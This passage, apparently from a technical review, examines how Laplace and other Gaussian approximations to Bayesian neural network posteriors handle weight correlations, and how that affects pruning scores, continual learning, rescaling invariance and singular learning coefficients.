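Although the method rests on a Laplace approximation, this formula has no curvature term and ranks connections by magnitude alone, because the posterior's width drops out to leading order. With the settings of the first simulation ($\sigma_1 = 0.01$, $\sigma_0 = 0.0005$, $\lambda = 0.00001$), it keeps every weight with magnitude above about 0.0027. The Hessian can enter later, when networks from several training runs are compared by their estimated marginal likelihood.

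Sun and colleagues prove that these estimates are consistent, meaning that they converge to 1 for connections in the true network and to 0 for all others as the number of training examples $n$ grows. The true network here is the smallest sparse network that approximates the target function to within a shrinking error. The proof needs the following conditions:

- The inputs are bounded and have a bounded density, and the activation function never changes faster than its input.
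- The true network's size, including factors for depth and width, grows more slowly than $n$, and its weights grow at most polynomially in $n$.
- The prior settings $\lambda$ and $\sigma_0$ shrink fast enough, while $\sigma_1$ stays within a prescribed range.
- Any network with nearly the right predictions has the right connections, apart from reordering units, flipping signs or rescaling weights.
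- The third and fourth derivatives of the log posterior, divided by $n$, remain bounded near the trained weights.
- The entries of the inverse Hessian are bounded for pairs of true connections and of order $1/K^2$ for all other pairs, where $K$ is the total number of connections.
- Nearly all the posterior probability lies close to the trained weights.

The first four conditions make the exact inclusion probabilities consistent. The last three justify the Laplace estimate, with an error of order $r^4/n$, where $r$ is the number of true connections and $n$ is the number of examples. With 50,000 examples, $r^4/n$ reaches 1 at about 15 true connections, so the theorem gives no practical assurance for networks with thousands of them. The last condition is also hard to reconcile with a network that has many separate settings of similar quality.

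In all ten datasets from a known sparse network, the method selected the five inputs that mattered out of 1,000. It missed no true connections, but 37.7 per cent of the connections it selected were false. Retraining and selecting again reduced that share to 15.2 per cent. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues also compared the method with a factorised variational Gaussian that ranks weights by signal-to-noise ratio, as Damage does for a quadratic loss. With about 20 per cent of a ResNet-20's weights left, magnitude thresholding reached 92.3 per cent accuracy and the signal-to-noise ranking reached 90.2 per cent. The two networks were also trained differently, so the two-point gap cannot be attributed to the ranking alone.

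## Correlations between weights: what is assumed and what sampling finds

If the weights are uncorrelated under the posterior, a removal score is the same whether the other weights are frozen or allowed to adjust. How much this choice matters for a real network therefore depends on how strong its weight correlations are. The Gaussian used to compute the score is a poor guide to their strength, because most practical Gaussians cannot represent many of the correlations.

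### Zeros that come from the method

The table lists the correlations that each kind of Gaussian can represent. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the successive weight settings from late in training. It records a variance for each weight and a few directions in which many weights move together.

| Gaussian | Two weights in the same layer | Two weights in different layers |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, or factorised variational | Always zero | Always zero |
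| Block-diagonal by layer | Any value | Always zero |
| K-FAC and EK-FAC | Restricted pattern | Always zero |
| SWAG | Through a few shared directions | Through a few shared directions |
| Full | Any value | Any value |

The Kronecker product in K-FAC restricts the correlations it can represent. Leaving the prior aside, the correlation between two weights in a layer is the product of a number for their inputs and a number for their outputs. If those numbers are 0.5 and 0.6, the correlation is 0.3. Two weights from the same pair of inputs to a single output unit have a correlation of 0.5, and this is the same for every output unit. K-FAC therefore cannot describe a layer in which the weights from two inputs are correlated for one output unit but not for another. Adding the prior precision, or correcting the eigenvalues as EK-FAC does, loosens this restriction but keeps the same eigenvectors.

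A zero correlation in the output of these methods is therefore not evidence that the network's weights are independent. Testing for independence requires a method that does not assume it.

### What Hamiltonian Monte Carlo finds

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples weight settings from the posterior without assuming that it is Gaussian. It treats the loss as a landscape and finds each new setting by giving an imaginary ball a random push, then using the gradients to follow its path for a while. With enough steps, the samples come from the true posterior, but nobody can be sure how many steps are enough.

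Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, used sampling to test MacKay's claim that the diagonal approximation fails "because of the strong posterior correlations in the parameters". MacKay had worked with very small networks. Farquhar sampled fully connected networks of about 1,000 weights, trained on a toy task of separating two interlocking crescents of points. Deeper networks had narrower layers to keep the total number of weights constant. Farquhar fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the samples and kept only the component with the largest mixture weight, so that the analysis covered a single peak of the posterior. Farquhar then compared a full Gaussian with a diagonal one, averaging over 20 restarts at each depth.

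One measure of error was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full Gaussian to the diagonal one. When both Gaussians have the correct marginal variances, this equals $-\tfrac12\log\det R$, where $R$ is the matrix of correlations between weights. It is zero if the weights are uncorrelated, and 0.83 nats for the coupled pair in the three-weight loss. The other, the Wasserstein distance, reflects how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Both errors were large in shallow networks and fell rapidly with depth, with every activation function tried and with none. The ReLU results are less reliable at some depths, where the sampled networks reached less than 95 per cent test accuracy instead of 99.

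For larger networks, Farquhar used samples that another group had published. They came from a ResNet-20, a convolutional network with connections that skip layers, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and from a recurrent network trained on film reviews. Most layers of the recurrent network had a nearly diagonal covariance, as did the small early layers of the ResNet. The ResNet's middle and later layers had stronger off-diagonal terms, as did its layers of 100 to 1,000 weights. Farquhar could not tell whether these terms came from the skip connections, the convolutions or the depth, or were artefacts of having few samples.

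The gaps in these measurements matter a great deal for attribution:

- The analysis left out every layer with more than 1,000 weights. In the standard ResNet-20 design, even the narrowest of the repeated convolutions has 2,304, so most of the network's weights are missing.
- For the large networks it examined each layer separately, so it found nothing out about covariance between layers, large or small.
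- None of the networks was a transformer, so there is no comparable measurement for attention heads.

The runs also produced only 150 samples each for CIFAR-100, 240 for CIFAR-10 and 400 for the film reviews. Even if the samples were independent, 150 of them would give each estimated correlation a standard error of about 0.08, and correlations of that size can matter. Suppose a weight has a correlation of 0.09 with each of 100 others, which are uncorrelated with one another. Together they account for $100 \times 0.09^2 = 81$ per cent of its variance, so its marginal variance is 5.26 times its conditional variance, as for weight 1 in the three-weight loss. On a plot of the covariance matrix, this weight would look almost independent. So few samples are also not enough to compute the conditional variances directly, because that requires inverting the covariance matrix. In a layer of 1,000 weights,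 a covariance matrix estimated from 150 samples has at least 851 zero eigenvalues and therefore no inverse.

### Why two diagonal Gaussians err in opposite directions

*Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) compares the predictions of diagonal and full Gaussians fitted to the same network, which is another way to judge the effect of omitting correlations. The network had two hidden layers of 50 units and was trained on 265 points from two banana-shaped classes. All predictions used the linearised network. The diagonal Laplace approximation was underconfident and the diagonal variational approximation was overconfident, while the two full-covariance versions behaved similarly. Immer and colleagues attribute the failure of the diagonal versions to the correlations they neglect, and the narrower variational posterior to that method's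 tendency to concentrate on one mode.

The opposite errors can arise even though both methods give weight $i$ the variance $1/H_{ii}$ on a quadratic loss, because a diagonal Gaussian on such a loss is too wide in some directions and too narrow in others. In the three-weight loss, the true variance is 0.53 in the direction where weights 1 and 2 increase together and 10 in the direction where one increases as the other decreases, but the diagonal Gaussian has a variance of 1 in both. Predictions near the training data depend mostly on directions that the data constrain tightly, where the diagonal Gaussian is too wide. Predictions far from the data can depend on the loosely constrained directions, where it is too narrow.

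Which error is larger depends on the Gaussian's overall width, which differs between the two methods because a classifier's loss is not quadratic. The loss has curvature $p(1-p)$ with respect to the log-odds $f$ of the correct class, where $p$ is the predicted probability of that class. At $f = 5$, $p$ is 99.3 per cent and the curvature is only 0.0066. The Laplace approximation uses this value, so confidently classified examples hardly narrow its Gaussian. A variational Gaussian uses the curvature averaged over its own spread. If that spread gives $f$ a standard deviation of 3, the average includes many less certain predictions and comes to about 0.041, six times as much, which makes the variational Gaussian narrower. This calculation goes beyond Immer and colleagues' explanation, but it fits their results. Excess width makes the diagonal Laplace version underconfident, while a narrower diagonal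 Gaussian has less excess width to offset its underestimate of the variance in the loose directions.

Immer and colleagues also compared the methods on eight small classification datasets. The table gives the test negative log-likelihood (lower is better) for four of them.

| Dataset | Trained weights only | Laplace, full | Laplace, diagonal | Variational, full | Variational, diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
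| Glass | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Vehicle | 0.420 | 0.428 | 0.618 | 0.402 | 0.432 |
| Digits | 0.094 | 0.250 | 0.409 | 0.150 | 0.149 |
| Satellite | 0.230 | 0.241 | 0.327 | 0.227 | 0.248 |

With the Laplace approximation, the full Gaussian scored better on all eight datasets, though on two of them the gap was only 0.01. With the variational approximation, it scored better on four and worse on four, and several of these differences were smaller than the margin of error. On the digits, the trained weights without any Gaussian scored better than every alternative. Modeling correlations helped the Laplace approximation more than the variational one, so predictive scores do not measure how correlated the weights are.

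### Protecting what a network has learned

Continual learning depends on the weight distribution more directly. A network learns task A and then task B, without access to A's data, and ought not to forget A. Bayes' rule suggests using the posterior from A as the prior for B. With a Laplace approximation around the weights $w^*$ learned on A, this adds the penalty

$$\tfrac12 (w-w^*)^\top H_A (w-w^*)$$

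to the loss on B. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, kept only a diagonal version and called the method elastic weight consolidation. Their penalty is

$$\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-w_i^*)^2,$$

where $F_i$ is the $i$-th diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix on task A and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. $F_i$ serves as an importance score for weight $i$, and it is a conditional precision. The method is thus a per-weight attribution put to work, since it protects a weight only as much as its score demands.

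The three-weight loss shows how the scores can mislead. Raising weight 1 by one unit and lowering weight 2 by one unit increases task A's loss by only 0.1, while raising both by one unit increases it by 1.9. With $\lambda = 1$, elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty of 1.0 for either change, so it penalizes the nearly harmless change too much and the damaging one too little. Changing $\lambda$ scales both penalties equally, so it cannot reproduce the true ratio of 19 to 1.

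Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, replaced the diagonal with Kronecker-factored blocks. They tested the methods on a sequence of 50 tasks, in each of which the network had to recognise handwritten digits after a different fixed shuffling of the pixels. The Kronecker-factored version reached a test accuracy of over 90 per cent across the sequence, substantially better than the diagonal versions. This is better evidence that correlations within layers matter than a predictive score is, because the penalty depends on how much the loss rises when weights move together. The result doesn't show how much the correlations between layers would add, since both kinds of approximation set them to zero.

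Farquhar argues that standard continual learning benchmarks have concealed failures of Bayesian methods. Shuffling the pixels of digit images to create new tasks makes each task unrealistically unlike the last. Bayesian sequential updating failed to prevent forgetting in a harder test, which split the classes into successive tasks and used one shared set of outputs for all of them. Success on shuffled digits shows that one matrix prevents forgetting better than another, but doesn't guarantee that either gives correct importance scores.

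### What surplus width does to correlations

One might expect correlations to grow with the size of a network, since more weights can stand in for one another. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, show that individual correlations tend to shrink instead. Their simplest example is a linear network with one input, one output and $M$ hidden units,

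$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} a_m b_m\,x,$$

in which every weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. Suppose that the data fix the slope $\sum_m a_m b_m$ at $\beta$. Flipping the signs of $a_m$ and $b_m$ together changes neither the function nor the prior probability, so every weight has a posterior mean of zero, and weights of different hidden units have zero covariance. The remaining covariances, between $a_m$ and $b_m$, are all equal by symmetry and must add up to $\beta$. Each is therefore $\beta/M$. With $\beta = \tau = 1$ and 100 hidden units, the correlation is about 0.01.

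These tiny correlations nevertheless carry everything the network has learned. If one keeps the means and variances but makes the weights independent, the slope averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 10, instead of being exactly 1. Every nonzero covariance between two weights links the first layer to the second, so the covariance matrix within each layer is diagonal. Examining one layer at a time, as Farquhar did with the ResNet, would therefore find no correlations. A Laplace approximation avoids this particular loss because it is centred on one trained setting of the weights, so its mean preserves the function. But the example shows that a posterior in which the weights depend on each other completely can have a nearly diagonal covariance.

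Kobialka and colleagues derive a covariance that shrinks as $1/M^2$ for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The result holds near the set of smallest-norm weights that fit the data, for a fixed assignment of surplus units to the units of a smaller network, and they stress that it does not determine the shape of the whole posterior. For deeper networks, they use the Gauss-Newton version of the Laplace approximation. In this approximation, the prior alone sets the variance in any direction that leaves all training outputs unchanged to first order. A network with 100,000 weights and 1,000 training outputs has at least 99,000 such directions, so the average marginal variance is at least 99 per cent of the prior's.

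If nearly every weight has about the same marginal variance $\tau^2$, a signal-to-noise score based on marginal variances just ranks the weights by magnitude. The variances then reflect the prior more than they reflect which weights are needed to fit the data.

Sampling suggests that real networks of moderate size are less uniform than this limit. Kobialka and colleagues sampled two networks of different sizes on a regression dataset of aerofoil noise and found intricate correlations in both, even where the distributions of single weights resembled the prior. They also drew far more samples than were used for the ResNet measurements, including 10 million from 10,000 separate runs for one network with four hidden layers on the same dataset. They often pooled samples across runs, whereas Farquhar deliberately stayed within one peak of the posterior, so the two sets of results describe somewhat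 different distributions, but neither supports treating the weights of a trained network as independent.

### Correlations built into the method

Some recent methods have the reverse property and produce correlations by design. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, write each weight matrix as $W = AB^\top$, where $A$ and $B$ have only $r$ columns each, and give all the entries of $A$ and $B$ independent Gaussian distributions. ("Singular" in their title refers to a distribution confined to low-rank matrices, not to a Hessian without an inverse.) Two weights in the same row of $W$ share entries of $A$, which gives them the covariance

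$$\mathrm{Cov}(W_{ij}, W_{ij'}) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \mathrm{Var}(A_{ik})\,\mathbb{E}[B_{jk}]\,\mathbb{E}[B_{j'k}].$$

Weights in the same column are correlated in the same way through $B$. Weights that share neither a row nor a column have zero covariance. The factorisation determines which weights can be correlated, and the data influence how strongly.

Toure and Stephens compared this posterior with a factorised one on several tasks. In predicting deaths in intensive care, the rank-15 version was better at detecting patients from an unfamiliar population, with an area under the curve of 0.802 against 0.770, but had a worse negative log-likelihood (0.433 against 0.401). In a small transformer that classified film reviews, accuracy was 80.6 per cent with the low-rank posterior and 75.2 per cent with the factorised one. The low-rank posterior also had far fewer parameters to fit, so representing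 correlations better is only one possible reason for these gains.

Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, apply a similar idea to language models. They leave the original weights $W^0$ frozen and learn an update $ARB$, in which $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices and only the small $r \times r$ core $R$ has a Gaussian posterior. The covariance of the full weight update is

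$$(B^\top \otimes A)\,\Sigma_R\,(B^\top \otimes A)^\top.$$

The full weights are generally correlated even when $\Sigma_R$ is diagonal, because each entry of $R$ affects many of them. With $r = 8$, a layer of a million weights can vary in at most 64 directions.

In tests on the language model RoBERTa-large, Dubovik and colleagues found that Kronecker-factored covariances for $R$ generally gave slightly better likelihoods and calibration than diagonal ones. The choice of $A$ and $B$ mattered more. On the two largest datasets, taking them from the leading singular vectors of the pretrained weights with $r = 8$ gave higher accuracy than using a basis of cosine waves with $r = 16$. The correlations between the full weights thus come largely from the choice of $A$ and $B$, which researchers make before fitting the posterior. A large correlation in such a model is therefore not evidence that the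 weights depend on each other in the network, just as a zero correlation in a diagonal Gaussian is not evidence that they are independent.

### Do deep networks need explicit correlations?

Farquhar argues, on theoretical and empirical grounds, that for many purposes deep networks do not need a posterior approximation that models correlations between weights. Under mild conditions, a factorised Gaussian over the weights of a sufficiently wide network with at least two hidden layers can come arbitrarily close to any target distribution over predictions. Depth helps because multiplying matrices of independent weights produces a matrix whose entries are correlated. In a linear network, three layers can exactly reproduce a single layer with a Kronecker-factored covariance, using fixed first and third matrices and a middle matrix with independent Gaussian entries.

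The experiments compare diagonal and structured covariances. On a small flower dataset, a diagonal covariance matched a full one once the network had two hidden layers. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-152, diagonal SWAG reached 80.0 per cent accuracy and low-rank SWAG 79.1 per cent. Low-rank SWAG had a slightly better negative log-likelihood (0.82 against 0.86) and about half the calibration error (0.028 against 0.057). Farquhar considers such differences small and inconsistent, which is fair for accuracy and likelihood but less so for calibration.

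This is a reasonable argument for using diagonal Gaussians to save compute in prediction, but it does not extend to attribution, because the theorem concerns the distribution of outputs and allows any distribution of weights that produces it. The three-layer construction even assigns the independent variances to different weights from those in the single layer it imitates. Farquhar makes an exception for transfer and continual learning, where the distribution of the weights themselves matters.

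Experiments with damping show that a Gaussian with less accurate variances can predict much better than one with more accurate variances. To keep the posterior precision in Kronecker form, Ritter and colleagues added $\sqrt\delta$ to the diagonal of each factor, where $\delta$ is the prior precision, instead of adding $\delta$ to the diagonal of their product. Immer and colleagues show that this damping introduces cross-terms that make the Gaussian too narrow. If the two factors have eigenvalues 100 and 0.01 in some direction and $\delta = 1$, the precision there should be $100 \times 0.01 + 1 = 2$, but the damped version gives $101 \times 1.01 \approx 102$. Yet when Immer and colleagues sampled weights for an image classifier and used them in the original network, it scored 80.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 with the damped Gaussian and 21.7 per cent with the undamped one.

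Two Gaussians can give identical predictions but rank the weights differently. Suppose that a network's output depends only on the sum of weights 1 and 2 in the three-weight loss. Under the full Gaussian, that sum has a variance of 1.05. The sum has the same distribution if the two weights keep their means but are independent, each with a variance of 0.53. With trained values of 1, weight 1 has a Surgeon score of 0.095 under the full Gaussian and 0.95 under the independent one. Weight 3 has a score of 0.18 under both, so it is the last of the three to be removed under the full Gaussian and the first under the independent one.

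## When weights can trade off against each other

The three-weight loss was quadratic, so its full Gaussian was exact and simpler matrices could only reduce accuracy. Real networks multiply the weights of one layer by those of the next, which makes the loss non-quadratic. A full Gaussian can then give a worse removal score than a diagonal one, even in a network with only two weights.

### A curve of minima

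Take a network whose output is $w_1w_2$ for an input of 1, and train it on a target of 1 with squared error:

$$L(w) = \tfrac12\,(w_1w_2-1)^2.$$

The loss is zero wherever $w_1w_2 = 1$. Its minima therefore form a curve, along which $w_2$ falls as $w_1$ rises. At any point on this curve the Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 1\\ 1 & w_1^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hessian's determinant is $w_1^2w_2^2 - 1 = 0$, so it has no inverse. At $(1,1)$ the curvature is 2 along the direction where both weights rise by equal amounts, and zero where one rises as the other falls by the same amount. The Gauss-Newton matrix is the same as the Hessian here because the residual is zero.

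Setting $w_1$ to zero makes the output zero and raises the loss to 0.5. No change to $w_2$ can help, since the network multiplies $w_2$ by zero. The Damage score, which freezes $w_2$, gives exactly 0.5, because the loss is quadratic in $w_1$ alone. The Surgeon score lets $w_2$ adjust, but it needs an inverse Hessian, so we have to add a damping constant $\tau$. At $(1,1)$ the score is then

$$S_1 = \frac{\tau\,(2+\tau)}{2\,(1+\tau)}.$$

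This is 0.095 for $\tau = 0.1$ and 0.001 for $\tau = 0.001$, and it tends to zero as the damping does. In the quadratic model, $w_2$ rises from 1 to 2 as $w_1$ falls to 0, without increasing the loss. The tangent to the curve of minima at $(1,1)$ passes through $(0,2)$, but the curve itself bends away and never reaches $w_1 = 0$. The true loss at $(0,2)$ is still 0.5.

The Damage score is based on changing one weight at a time, and the quadratic model is exact for such changes in this network. The Surgeon score also depends on the coupling between the weights, which the model describes correctly only near their trained values. The richer Gaussian gives less accurate results here, even for predicting the loss after the other weight adjusts.

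Treating both weights as one component doesn't help. The component formula $\tfrac12 w^\top Hw$ gives 2 and the two Damage scores sum to 1.0, but deleting both weights raises the loss by only 0.5. Multiplying both weights by a gate $z$ makes the loss $\tfrac12(z^2-1)^2$, which curves so sharply near $z=1$ that a quadratic approximation there overestimates the loss at $z=0$.

The Surgeon score is sometimes right in such cases. One example is a slightly larger network with output $w_1w_2 + w_3w_4$, the same target and all four weights at 0.71. Removing $w_1$ raises the loss by 0.125 if the other weights stay fixed, but by nothing if they can adjust, because $w_3w_4$ can rise to 1. The Surgeon score again tends to zero, this time correctly. Its one-step adjustment raises each remaining weight by 0.24. The change to $w_2$ has no effect because $w_1$ is gone, but the loss is still only 0.006.

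The effect of deleting a weight depends on whether another path through the network can take over from it, and the Hessian doesn't show this. Its entries are all 1 in the two-weight network at $(1,1)$ and all 0.5 in the four-weight network. In the four-weight network, the entry coupling $w_1$ to $w_2$, which cannot replace it, is therefore the same as the entry coupling $w_1$ to $w_3$, which can.

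### One function, several scores

The settings $(1,1)$ and $(2,0.5)$ compute the same function, so any measure of how much that function depends on a weight should have the same value at both. The table gives the scores for $w_1$ and $w_2$, in that order.

| Score | At (1, 1) | At (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rise in loss on removal | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Damage, no damping | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
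| Damage, damping 0.1 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.70, 0.51 |
| Surgeon, damping 0.1 | 0.095, 0.095 | 0.21, 0.16 |
| Squared magnitude | 1, 1 | 4, 0.25 |

Doubling $w_1$ and halving $w_2$ divides the curvature for $w_1$ by four and multiplies $w_1^2$ by four, so the undamped Damage score $\tfrac12H_{11}w_1^2$ stays the same. A prior precision $\tau$ adds $\tfrac12\tau w_1^2$ to the score, which quadruples. Optimal Posterior Damage changes in the same way when every weight has the same fixed prior.

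For small damping, both Surgeon scores are close to $\tfrac12\tau(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, so they depend only on the damping constant $\tau$ and the length of the weight vector, which has no upper limit along the curve of minima. At $(10, 0.1)$ with $\tau = 0.1$, the Surgeon score of $w_1$ is 5.0, ten times the actual increase in loss from removing it.

One might hope to avoid an arbitrary constant by choosing the prior precision that maximises the marginal likelihood. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, solve this problem for a network with two positive weights. With one training example, as here, their answer is

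$$\tau^\star = \frac{-q+\sqrt{q^2+4}}{2}, \qquad q = w_1^2+w_2^2.$$

This gives 0.41 at $(1,1)$ and 0.22 at $(2,0.5)$, so the chosen prior also depends on how the network divides the product between its weights. With these values, both Surgeon scores are 0.35 at $(1,1)$, and they are 0.47 and 0.26 at $(2,0.5)$.

### Rescaling a ReLU network

Every hidden unit in an ordinary ReLU network has the same freedom. For any positive $\alpha$, multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$, and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ cancels the change. If a diagonal matrix $D$ collects all these factors, the weights change from $w$ to $Dw$ and the curvature matrix $C$ changes to

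$$D^{-1}C\,D^{-1}.$$

Pal and Rai show that K-FAC matrices follow this rule too. The undamped score $\tfrac12 w_C^\top H_{CC}w_C$ is therefore the same for every rescaled version of the network, whether $C$ is a single weight or a whole component. A prior with the same precision for every weight doesn't follow the rule, so adding it to the curvature makes the score depend on the scale. Attention heads can be rescaled in a similar way, since doubling a head's query weights and halving its key weights leaves their product unchanged.

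A weight's magnitude can also depend on units of measurement. *Magnitude and Uncertainty Pruning Criterion for Neural Networks* (2019) gives the example of a linear model with weights 10 and 0.1. Recording the second input in kilometres instead of metres multiplies its weight by 1,000, which reverses the order in which magnitude pruning removes the two weights. Dividing each weight by an estimate of its uncertainty cancels the change if the estimate scales with the weight, but an estimate from a damped Gaussian doesn't fully scale with it.

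Learning a separate prior for each weight can restore the cancellation. In the formula behind Dhahri and colleagues' SpaM method, rescaling a weight changes its best prior precision and its curvature by the same factor, so the score, which is the ratio of the two, stays the same.

Pal and Rai measured the effect of rescaling on a network with two hidden layers, trained to classify images of clothing. They made 20 versions with random scale factors, typically between about 0.4 and 2.7 for each unit, and checked that the outputs agreed to within numerical error. They then fitted a diagonal Laplace approximation to each version. The selected prior precision varied by a factor of 4.1, and the predicted probability of a class differed by up to 0.26 between versions. In a related test on CIFAR-10, the marginal likelihood was higher for a network 64 units wide than for one 128 units wide. Rescaling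 the narrower network more strongly than the wider one reversed that ranking in all 400 comparisons, although neither network's predictions had changed.

Weight decay favours the setting with the smallest squared norm, in which each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal length, as they do at $(1,1)$, so training doesn't choose scales at random. In Pal and Rai's experiments, the log of the selected precision had a standard deviation of 0.016 when the clothing network was retrained, compared with 0.356 when it was randomly rescaled. The ResNets they tested were also close to balance after ordinary training. But a convolutional network without normalisation layers was evidently not, because balancing its units before fitting K-FAC lowered the negative log-likelihood from 0.877 to 0.734 with almost no change in accuracy. Random rescaling therefore exaggerates the problem for many trained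 networks, but a practitioner cannot assume that training has removed it.

### Singular models and the learning coefficient

A prior makes the precision matrix invertible, but it doesn't make the loss quadratic. Comparing the average excess loss $K$ under the true posterior with the value a Gaussian predicts shows the resulting error. $K$ is the mean loss per training example minus its minimum, and $n$ is the number of examples.

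In a regular model, where the Hessian is invertible, the posterior becomes Gaussian around an isolated minimum as $n$ grows. A direction with curvature $h$ has variance $1/(nh)$, so it adds $\tfrac12h\cdot 1/(nh) = 1/(2n)$ to the average excess loss. The curvature cancels, so each of the $d$ weights contributes the same amount, for a total of $d/(2n)$.

For singular models, Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, explain how a theorem of Sumio Watanabe replaces $d/2$ with a number $\lambda$, the learning coefficient:

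$$n\,\langle K\rangle \to \lambda \quad\text{as } n\to\infty.$$

The angle brackets denote an average over the posterior. The coefficient can be much smaller than $d/2$. On the curve $w_1w_2 = 1$ it is $\tfrac12$ instead of 1, because only one of the two directions raises the loss.

That case is easy, since counting the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian gives the right answer. It fails if the target is 0 instead of 1, which gives

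$$K(w) = \tfrac12\,w_1^2w_2^2.$$

The minima now form two lines, the axes $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 0$, which cross at the origin. Every second derivative is zero there, so counting eigenvalues suggests a coefficient of 0. The general definition uses the function

$$\zeta(z) = \int K(w)^z\,\pi(w)\,dw,$$

where $\pi$ is the prior density. This function has poles, points at which it becomes infinite, and the largest of them lies at $z = -\lambda$. With a constant prior on the square from −1 to 1, the integral splits into one factor for each weight:

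$$\zeta(z) \propto 2^{-z}\left(\int_{-1}^{1}|w|^{2z}\,dw\right)^2 = 2^{-z}\left(\frac{2}{2z+1}\right)^2.$$

The pole is at $z = -\tfrac12$, so the coefficient is $\tfrac12$, half the regular value of 1. The pole has order 2 because both factors become infinite at the same point. This order, called the multiplicity, slows the convergence of $n\langle K\rangle$ to $\tfrac12$. With independent standard normal priors on the two weights, $n\langle K\rangle$ is about 0.41 for 10,000 examples and 0.43 for a million.

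A Laplace approximation at the origin does far worse. The loss has no curvature there, so the Gaussian is the prior. With 10,000 examples, averaging the true loss over this Gaussian gives $n\langle K\rangle = 5{,}000$, while averaging the quadratic approximation gives 0. The true posterior extends far along both axes, where one weight can be large as long as the other is nearly zero, and no Gaussian centred on the origin has that shape.

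Rescaling doesn't change the learning coefficient, but the coefficient is a single number for a region of weight space, so it doesn't show how much of the $\tfrac12$ comes from $w_1$ and how much from $w_2$. To study one component, researchers therefore use a version that measures the excess loss while only that component's weights vary. Elliott and Murfet point out that influence formulas containing $H^{-1}$ are undefined when the Hessian $H$ is singular, whereas covariances under the posterior itself remain well defined.

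### Better predictions from the same covariance

The most common remedy for a poor Gaussian approximation is to make predictions with the linearised network, which gave better results in the tests by Weber and colleagues. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) explains why this works by dividing weight changes into those that alter the training outputs to first order and those that do not. Only the prior limits the Gaussian's width along the second kind.

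At $(1,1)$ with damping 0.1, the flat direction has a variance of 10. Moving one standard deviation along it leads to about $(3.24, -1.24)$, where the original network outputs −4 instead of 1. The linearised network outputs $w_1+w_2-1$, which is still 1 there. Linearisation therefore removes the effect of moves that the Gaussian wrongly treats as harmless.

Roy and colleagues also tested Laplace diffusion. It takes many small random steps through weight space, recomputes the Gauss-Newton matrix as it goes, and moves only in directions that change the training outputs. The table gives test accuracies in per cent. All methods in the same row used the same prior precision.

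| Training data | Gaussian samples, original network | Gaussian samples, linearised network | Laplace diffusion, original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 14.6 | 92.6 | 98.7 |
| Clothing | 9.8 | 86.2 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.7 | 86.3 | 90.5 |

Ordinary sampling clearly failed. The gap between linearisation and diffusion is harder to interpret, because 92.6 per cent is low for handwritten digits and the shared prior precision may have been a poor choice for linearisation. On CIFAR-10, Roy and colleagues needed a large prior precision to get any meaningful results from ordinary sampling.

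Linearisation doesn't repair attribution to weights. It changes the network that makes the predictions but keeps the covariance, so the Surgeon score at $(1,1)$ is still 0.095. That score is appropriate for the linearised network, where raising $w_2$ from 1 to 2 makes up for the loss of $w_1$, but it is wrong for the original network. The score's dependence on scale can also be hard to detect from predictions. Between $(1,1)$ and $(2,0.5)$, the variance of the linearised output changes only from 0.95 to 0.98, while the Surgeon score of $w_1$ more than doubles.

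Laplace diffusion doesn't fix this either. Its first step from $(1,1)$ moves both weights by equal amounts in the same direction, which gives them a correlation of +1, compared with −0.91 under the damped Laplace Gaussian. If we score each weight by its squared value divided by its variance in the first step, the two weights tie at $(1,1)$, but at $(2,0.5)$ $w_1$ scores 256 times as high as $w_2$. This happens because the steps are perpendicular to the curve of minima, and rescaling the weights changes which directions are perpendicular. A method can therefore treat equivalent functions more consistently and still score their weights inconsistently.

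In *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks*, Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues (2023) instead generate each sample by following a curved path through weight space. They draw a displacement from the ordinary Laplace Gaussian and use it as the path's starting velocity. Distance along the path includes changes in the loss as well as changes in the weights, so the path tends to turn away from steep increases in the loss. They report consistent improvements over the ordinary Laplace approximation across their tasks, and less sensitivity to the choice of prior. But they show that the Gaussian from which they draw the displacement has the same covariance as the ordinary one, so a removal score computed from that covariance doesn't change. The spread of the samples generated along the curved paths would give different scores, but computing it requires solving a differential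 equation for each sample.

Søren Hauberg, a co-author of both papers, called Riemannian diffusion "too expensive to be worth it" in his slides for an August 2026 lecture to doctoral students at the Technical University of Denmark. He added that his group does not currently recommend its own methods.

### Scores that survive rescaling

Pal and Rai's method changes the covariance itself. It rescales each hidden unit until its incoming and outgoing weights satisfy a fixed balance condition, then fits a Laplace approximation with the same prior precision for every weight. This is equivalent to keeping the original weights and giving each one a prior precision that depends on its scale. At $(2,0.5)$, a common precision of 0.1 becomes 0.025 for $w_1$ and 0.4 for $w_2$. Both Surgeon scores are then 0.095, the same as at $(1,1)$.

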